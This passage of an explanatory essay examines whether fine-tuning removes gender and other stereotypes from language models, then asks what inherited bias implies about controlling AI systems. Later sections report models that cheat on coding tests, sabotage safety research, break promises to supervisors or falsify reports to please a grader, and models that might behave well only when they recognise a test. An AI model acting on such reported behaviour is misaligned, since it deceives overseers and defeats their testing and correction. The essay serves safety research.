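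Internal and output measures of bias may correlate weakly partly because they test different words. An internal measure based on words such as "algebra" and "poetry" may not predict mistakes about nurses and farmers. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis using words from the output tests for the internal measure. The correlation became moderate to high for pronouns but stayed near zero for hate speech. *Choose Your Lenses* (Orgad and Belinkov, 2022) likewise shows that a correlation between internal and output bias can depend on which texts researchers use for the internal measure.

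Bouchouchi and colleagues used identical prompts and found a high correlation for professions, which they contrast with the earlier results. However, the two teams asked different questions. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues tested whether models with more internal bias also had more biased outputs. Bouchouchi's team tested whether, within one model, professions nearer the female end of the direction also produced more female completions. Both results can be true, since two models might rank nurses, cooks and electricians in the same order internally while one writes "she" for nearly every nurse and the other mostly writes "they".

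A model's outputs can also contradict its internal associations. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) studied models that describe pictures. When a worker's gender wasn't visible, the models generally wrote "a person". When they did state a gender, it was mostly male, even for occupations that their activations associated with women. An internal measure would have predicted the wrong bias for those occupations.

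Pearman, Osborne and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning*, found that asking a model to reason step by step made some attention heads more balanced but didn't consistently reduce biased answers. They also found that gender bias remained in the model's activations.

### Knowing a stereotype and acting on it

Bouchouchi and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mostly controls whether gender associations appear in a model's output and leaves the associations in place. Their results support this, but an association isn't always a bias. A model has to represent the link people make between nursing and women to explain a 1950s job advertisement, or to detect that a textbook calls every nurse "she". Erasing the association could make the model worse at detecting sexism, just as Llama would be worse at describing the two US parties without its partisan direction.

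A historian with no prejudice against women could produce the stereotypes that the 1950s instruction calls for. The models' answers therefore show that the models still encode these stereotypes, but not that they tend to use them. The study also compares these answers with the original models' answers to plain prompts, not to the 1950s instruction, so it can't show whether fine-tuning made the models less likely to follow such an instruction.

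The bedtime stories are much better evidence of bias, because the prompt "Write a bedtime story about a nurse" doesn't specify a woman. A single story about Nurse Emma is fine, but if a model makes almost every nurse a woman and every electrician a man across 60 stories each, it is using the stereotype where the task doesn't require it.

Chen's team found that models follow stereotypes more closely than they follow workforce figures, so the models aren't only reflecting the real workforce. Those figures would be relevant if someone asked for a realistic portrait of a hospital, but they're no reason to choose a particular hero for a child's bedtime story. Bolukbasi and colleagues considered the argument that gender associations can be useful statistics, but advised developers to prefer neutrality because of the risk of amplifying stereotypes.

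An association that affects only answers about stereotypes is best regarded as knowledge. It becomes a bias when it affects other answers without a good reason. The experiments on Llama suggest that the same direction inside the model carries both the knowledge and the bias, since removing it changed the 1950s descriptions as well as the stories. An association that causes no bias now can still be a risk, because it may bias answers in a new kind of task.

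### Evidence that could separate the two

One approach is to measure what a model associates with a group and then test whether those associations change decisions they shouldn't affect. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) did this for social class, using Chilean surnames. Eight models first estimated how likely people with certain surnames were to have attended prestigious schools and universities. They then scored invented applicants for jobs, university places, fellowships and legal aid, with only the names changed.

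Gemini 3.6 Flash assigned elite surnames a probability of high status 62 percentage points higher than common ones, but its scores for applicants with the two kinds of surname differed by only 0.01 points. In five of the eight models, any effect on the scores was too small to matter by a standard set in advance. Models with stronger associations didn't reliably show larger effects (r = 0.20), though eight models are too few to measure this precisely. The study inferred the associations from the models' answers, not their activations.

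These models seem to have encoded what the surnames suggested without using it. But the applications contained plenty of relevant evidence, and stereotypes may have more effect without such evidence, as covert racial bias did. The bedtime stories are an extreme case, since the prompt gives no information about the character except a job.

A researcher could also reverse the 1950s instruction by asking for stories set in a town where most electricians are women and most nurses are men. If the model complies as easily as it did with the 1950s instruction, it is probably just following the prompt. If it keeps reverting to male electricians, the stereotype is acting as a default.

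A more precise internal edit could also help. Removing the whole gender direction affects both the model's knowledge and its stereotyped choices. An edit would show that the two are separable if it made nurses in the model's stories men as often as women but left the model able to say which jobs people associate with women. Shan and Mueller similarly reduced stereotypes without making a model worse at recognising which group a name suggests.

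Researchers could also fine-tune a corrected model on ordinary text unrelated to gender, then have it write the stories again. If the stereotypes quickly became stronger, the earlier fix had probably only suppressed them. Retraining the last layer similarly restored the bias in predicting professions. Companies often fine-tune a model for their own purposes after its developer has tested it, so this test would also show whether the fix is likely to last in use.

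## What inherited bias implies about control of AI systems

If a stereotype can survive training meant to remove it, a more dangerous trait might survive too. Some people therefore see the everyday biases of AI systems as a warning that developers could lose control of them. Their argument has four steps:

1. Developers put traits into their models without meaning to.
2. They often notice these traits late.
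3. When they correct a model's outputs, they may leave the cause in place.
4. A dangerous aim could therefore enter a model in the same way and survive the same kind of correction.

The essay *Asking Nicely* cites ChatGPT's goblins and a later incident to warn that a model may seem more aligned after a fix without being so. It compares such fixes to convincing a teenager that he can't threaten people with scissors, without addressing why he picked them up. The essay goes too far in claiming that OpenAI's researchers understand ChatGPT too poorly to respond to the goblins as engineers respond to a plane crash. OpenAI traced the habit to a training reward and removed that reward, which is roughly what crash investigators do.

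Others think a bias is weak evidence of dangerous aims. One commenter on *Physics of RL*, a post about how reinforcement learning changes a model's habits, writes that a model that has simply learned the wrong lesson "would not actively resist efforts to detect it".

### A bias is not an aim

In this argument, an aim is a tendency to choose whatever actions lead to a certain result, and to switch actions when circumstances change. The school's essay marker takes half a point off village essays whether or not anyone is checking. If it aimed to keep rural pupils out of university, it might mark fairly during an inspection and write them weaker references afterwards.

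None of the stereotype studies reports anything like this. The hiring models that Karvonen and Marks tested passed simple tests and failed realistic ones, but probably because the realistic prompts made them more selective, not because they recognised a test.

A model can also retain knowledge of a stereotype without aiming to act on it, just as it can explain how embezzlement works without being inclined to embezzle. After fine-tuning, Llama could still describe nurses as people did in the 1950s, but it did so only because researchers asked it to.

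The difference matters because ordinary testing works much better on a trait that doesn't adapt. Suppose a bias affects one answer in 20, and a tester checks 100 answers. The chance of seeing it at least once is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

Now suppose a model would act on a harmful aim equally often, but recognises nine tests in ten and behaves well in those. The tester would see the harmful behaviour in only one answer in 200, and the chance of catching it at all would fall to

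1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

A model's inherited stereotypes don't by themselves show that people could lose control of it. That conclusion also requires evidence that training gives the model aims, and that those aims make it harder to test or correct.

### What the cases of bias do support

Developers almost certainly put in traits they didn't intend, often by rewarding or predicting something slightly different from what they want, as Optum did when it predicted medical costs. Riedl told Northeastern Global News (2026), in an interview about the goblins, that a model may optimise for a quality such as nerdiness "in a very narrow way" that its developer never had in mind.

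The time it takes to notice a bias varies widely. Users spotted Grok's remarks about "white genocide" within a day, but OpenAI needed months to trace the goblins, and the health-care algorithm was in wide use before outsiders compared its scores with medical records. These examples may make detection look easier than it is, because they include only biases that were found. However, OpenAI was slow partly because the goblins seemed harmless, and a company would presumably act faster if it saw its model deleting users' files.

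Most of the evidence that fixes leave the cause in place comes from fixes to outputs, such as Google's blocked label and the Codex ban on mentioning goblins. But changing the target that caused the health-care algorithm's bias removed most of that bias in testing. Fixing the source could also work on a dangerous aim, if developers knew that the aim was there and which part of training had produced it.

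### When rewarding one fault brings others

A small mistake in a reward can affect far more than the rewarded behaviour. Anthropic found that training Claude to cheat on coding tasks also taught it to misbehave in unrelated ways, such as sabotaging safety research and expressing a desire for world domination. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

Anthropic's explanation is that a chatbot plays a character and training refines which character it plays. Examples of cheating teach the model how to cheat and also provide evidence about what kind of character cheats.

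A made-up calculation shows how strong this evidence could be. Suppose that 5% of the characters a model could play are malicious and 95% are honest. Malicious ones cheat on 60% of tasks and honest ones on 2%, so each example of cheating multiplies the odds of a malicious character by 60/2, or 30:

(5 / 95) × 30 ≈ 1.6

One example raises the probability of a malicious character from 5% to 61%, and a second raises it to 98%.

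The same reasoning suggests a remedy called inoculation prompting, in which the training instructions say that exploiting the test is allowed. An honest character might then exploit it as often as a malicious one, which would make the ratio 1 and leave the odds unchanged. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) describe this as only a partial remedy in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They cite work by Dubiński and colleagues, who found that common fixes can hide the misbehaviour so that it appears only in certain contexts.

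This supports the argument better than any stereotype does, because the starting point can be an ordinary mistake. A developer who writes a sloppy coding test may reward cheating without meaning to, much as OpenAI rewarded mentions of goblins. But the explanation also suggests that most inherited biases, such as a fondness for goblins or for the word "freedom", shouldn't have this effect, because unlike cheating they aren't evidence of bad character. A prejudice against a dialect might be an intermediate case, and it would be worth testing whether training on prejudiced judgements makes a model worse in other ways.

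A model that talks about world domination is also fairly easy to catch, and talking about it is different from pursuing it steadily and in secret.

### Testing whether a model works for its grader

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, looked for something closer to an aim, which they call "reward-seeking". A model is reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's outputs, for example by running its code.

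A reward-seeking model and a well-aligned one behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Reading a model's written reasoning helps only a little in telling the two apart. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two saved stages of OpenAI's o3 mentioned graders in 30–32% of transcripts, but a model can act on a belief without writing it down. Telling a model in the prompt what the grader wants doesn't work well either, because the model may recognise the test. In one example, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

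The researchers changed the models' beliefs by fine-tuning them on invented documents, such as news articles, memos and blog posts. For one copy of a model, the documents said that the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. For a second copy, they reversed the two preferences. About 4,600 documents described each side's preference. The documents never described how models behaved, so the models had no example to imitate.

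The opposing preferences are important. If the documents mentioned only the grader's taste for double quotation marks, a model that cared only about users might conclude that users liked them too. Setting the two against each other forces a choice:

gap = rate of style A when the grader prefers A and users prefer B − rate of style A when the grader prefers B and users prefer A

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

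To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of an open OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please in most comparisons, but the version trained to please users still leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four tests. The original model already leaned this way, and the extra training may have been too weak to overcome it.

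They then applied the method to four saved stages of o3 from a training run that focused on its abilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the later stages sided more with the grader against users, leadership and a fictional EU law. When the documents set those other authorities against one another, how much the models favored one over another changed much less between stages, so the models hadn't simply become more responsive to whatever they read.

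### Promises broken for a better score

Quotation marks are harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. A model had to promise its supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could finish its coding task only by using it. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The table shows how often models broke the promise and the odds ratio calculated from the two percentages.

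| Stage of o3's training | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2.1 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

The late model broke its promise about as often before it was given any of the documents, so the 87% does not show that they taught it to lie. The documents had their main effect in the other condition, where telling the model that the grader rewarded honesty led it to keep its promise 91% of the time. This large improvement depended on the model's belief about the grader, so its honesty might disappear if it believed nobody was grading it. Results were similar in a second test, in which a model could falsify reports to regulators.

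Training that rewards cheating seems to strengthen reward-seeking. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained two open models to pass coding tests, and both learned to edit the tests instead of solving the problems. On one choice of coding style, the average gap in favor of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5.

Reward-seeking could also make later corrections less effective. If developers punish a reward-seeking model for lying, it may learn only that this particular grader penalizes lies. In earlier work by some of the same researchers, alignment training carried over less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders. Reward-seeking is the closest thing in these experiments to an aim that survives correction, and it could survive without the model resisting training.

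The evidence that ordinary reinforcement learning increases reward-seeking comes from one run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports that the effect didn't appear in an attempted replication on OLMo 3, which has public versions from before and after this kind of training.

That result is hard to interpret. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training many times before the method worked reliably, and they warn that finding no effect on a new model could mean the setup was poor. OLMo 3 may also have had too little reinforcement learning for the effect to develop. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that every model trained this way becomes reward-seeking.

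A reward-seeking model isn't necessarily hostile. The author's reply to a comment on *Physics of RL* suggests that such a model might behave well without a grader if it worked out what a good one would reward.

### Why reward-seeking might spread

Reinforcement learning makes a way of thinking more common if it tends to earn high rewards. Suppose a model thinks about the grader in 1% of its attempts at a task and succeeds in 80% of those, compared with 40% of its other attempts. If each round of training reproduces attempts in proportion to their success, the odds of thinking about the grader double every round. They start at 1 to 99, and after seven rounds they are

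(1 / 99) × 2⁷ = 128 / 99

so the model now thinks about the grader in 56% of its attempts. If the other attempts had quickly improved to an 80% success rate as well, the growth would have stopped.

*Physics of RL* models this competition in more detail. A model can learn a separate skill for each kind of task, or it can learn to work out what the grader rewards. If each skill helps little on other tasks but thinking about the grader helps on all of them, adding more kinds of task favors thinking about the grader. In the simulations, even a very rare tendency to think about the grader could become dominant if training included enough kinds of task.

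The result depends on the simulation's assumptions. Thinking about the grader has to raise rewards on average and transfer between tasks at least as well as the separate skills do. The simulation also classifies every attempt as either reward-seeking or not, and assumes that improving at one approach never helps with the other. The post calls some of these assumptions unrealistic and proposes experiments to measure the relevant quantities in real language models.

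Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures in training make a trait more or less common. The paper also tests the framework on language models.

Approaches other than reward-seeking also help across many tasks. One commenter on *Physics of RL* notes that arithmetic is useful almost everywhere. Varied training should favor careful reasoning and checking one's work for the same reason, and developers want more of both. The commenter also argues that if a model needs the separate skills anyway, learning to think about the grader as well might not be worth the effort.

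These theories make biases and aims look more alike in how training strengthens them. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) proposes describing models by the computations that influence their actions, some of which are active only in certain contexts. In those terms, mentioning goblins and working out what the grader wants are both patterns that get stronger when training rewards them. A reward that differs slightly from what the developer wants could accidentally strengthen either one.

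A model that likes goblins will mention goblins, but one that tries to satisfy its grader may keep promises in one setting and break them in another. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, therefore urges developers to ask whether a change in training alters a model's actions or its motivations, and to be modest about how well they can predict the effect on motivations. Developers can't find out which has changed by testing one behaviour, such as lying about a tool.

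### Finding an objective that someone has hidden

If a model did have a hidden objective, developers would need a way to find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues built a model to practise on. They used invented documents to give it 52 false beliefs about what reward models score highly, and it began to act on them. One such belief was that reward models give recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate, even when chocolate is completely inappropriate. They then trained the model to hide these biases and asked researchers to discover its objective.

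This model shows the link between bias and aims more directly than the goblins do. Each of its beliefs is about a small, rather silly bias, but together they give the model many ways to score well with a reward model at the user's expense.

*Diff Mining* (2026) tested an automatic method on this model. The method compares the scores a model gives to possible next words before and after fine-tuning, and lists the words that fine-tuning favored. The list included "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language that appears in another of the false beliefs. Several of the top entries were "AI", which pointed to what the beliefs had in common. Training the model to conceal its biases had not removed these traces.

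That is encouraging, since the method doesn't rely on the model to disclose a hidden objective. But it needs an earlier version of the model for comparison, which outsiders often lack. The words it found were also conspicuous because the researchers had planted unusual facts. A tendency to please graders that developed gradually during reinforcement learning might not produce such conspicuous words. Someone still has to interpret the list, because "chocolate" could reflect either a hidden objective or training on many recipes.

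### The same mistake in many systems

Inherited bias can do serious harm even if it serves no aim, particularly if many systems share it. Someone wrongly rejected by one employer can apply to another, but this helps much less if both use models that make the same mistake.

Suppose that each of five employers' models wrongly rejects 10% of good applicants. If the errors are independent, the chance that all five reject the same good applicant is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. Now suppose that for 30% of applicants the five models effectively make a single shared judgement, and for the rest they judge independently. With error rate e, n employers and a shared fraction c, the chance that all of them are wrong is

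c × e + (1 − c) × eⁿ

This comes to about 3%. Each model still wrongly rejects 10% of good applicants, so testing the models one at a time would show no difference. To find the problem, someone has to compare the models' mistakes on the same applicants.

Real systems share errors for several reasons. Companies may choose the same poor target, as health-care companies did, or build on the same few base models. They also train on similar web text, which may be why all 19 models in one dialect study rated speakers of African American English as less educated. Distillation can also pass a bias from one model to another.

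Shared errors also weaken the common safeguard of having one model check another's work. If both models have the same bias, the checker will approve the biased decision.

### Slanted assistants and their users

An assistant with a political slant could influence many people at once without its developer knowing. Random mistakes largely cancel out in an election because they push some users one way and some the other, but a consistent slant pushes users in the same direction. In a hypothetical country where 50 million voters use the same assistant, a slant that changed the vote of one user in 1,000 would shift 50,000 votes.

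How much slant users encounter depends on the assistant and the question. Grok recommended the Republican in nearly all the US races in the October 2026 study, while in the Princeton study ChatGPT almost never told users how to vote. ChatGPT's memory moved answers slightly toward the user's own party, however, which would tend to reinforce users' opinions rather than change them.

Both studies measured what the assistants wrote, not how people voted. Someone who asks Grok for a recommendation may already lean Republican, or may ignore the advice. The hiring experiments that Marin-Llobet and colleagues review show people adopting a model's bias, but following advice about an unfamiliar applicant is probably easier than changing a political view. To measure persuasion, researchers would have to randomly assign people to assistants with different slants and ask for their opinions before and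 after.

This risk does not depend on the assistant having an aim, because an accidental slant would change the same votes as a deliberate one if both produced the same answers.

### What follows for errors and for manipulation

The cases of bias support the modest conclusion that developers can't assume a model has only the traits they chose, or that a trait is gone because it no longer shows in the outputs they test. This applies to dangerous traits as much as to stereotypes, and it is a good reason to look for the causes of traits, test models in realistic settings and retest them after further training.

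Stereotypes in a model's outputs are not evidence about its motives, so they don't show that it probably has a hidden aim. The o3 experiments do provide some evidence about motives, because the model's behaviour changed with its beliefs about the grader. They also suggest that ordinary training can strengthen this behaviour. Loss of control would further require an aim that persists when nobody is grading, enough ability to act on it, and developers who fail to find or remove it. Reward-seeking and emergent misalignment are better evidence for worries about losing control than stereotypes such as always portraying nurses as women.

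When developers manipulate a system deliberately, the main question is instead who is allowed to control its outputs and who can check them. When xAI edited Grok's instructions, many of its political answers changed within days, so the company had considerable control over what Grok wrote. It had less control over side effects, such as Grok's praise for Hitler.

Inherited biases aren't designed to pass tests, but a person who hides a slant or a secret loyalty in a model can find out which tests the company runs, choose a slant that passes them, and try again if someone notices. The model doesn't need a goal of its own for this to work. Better training data and rewards won't stop such a person, who may be in charge of them, so the company also needs records of who changed what and reviewers whom that person can't overrule.
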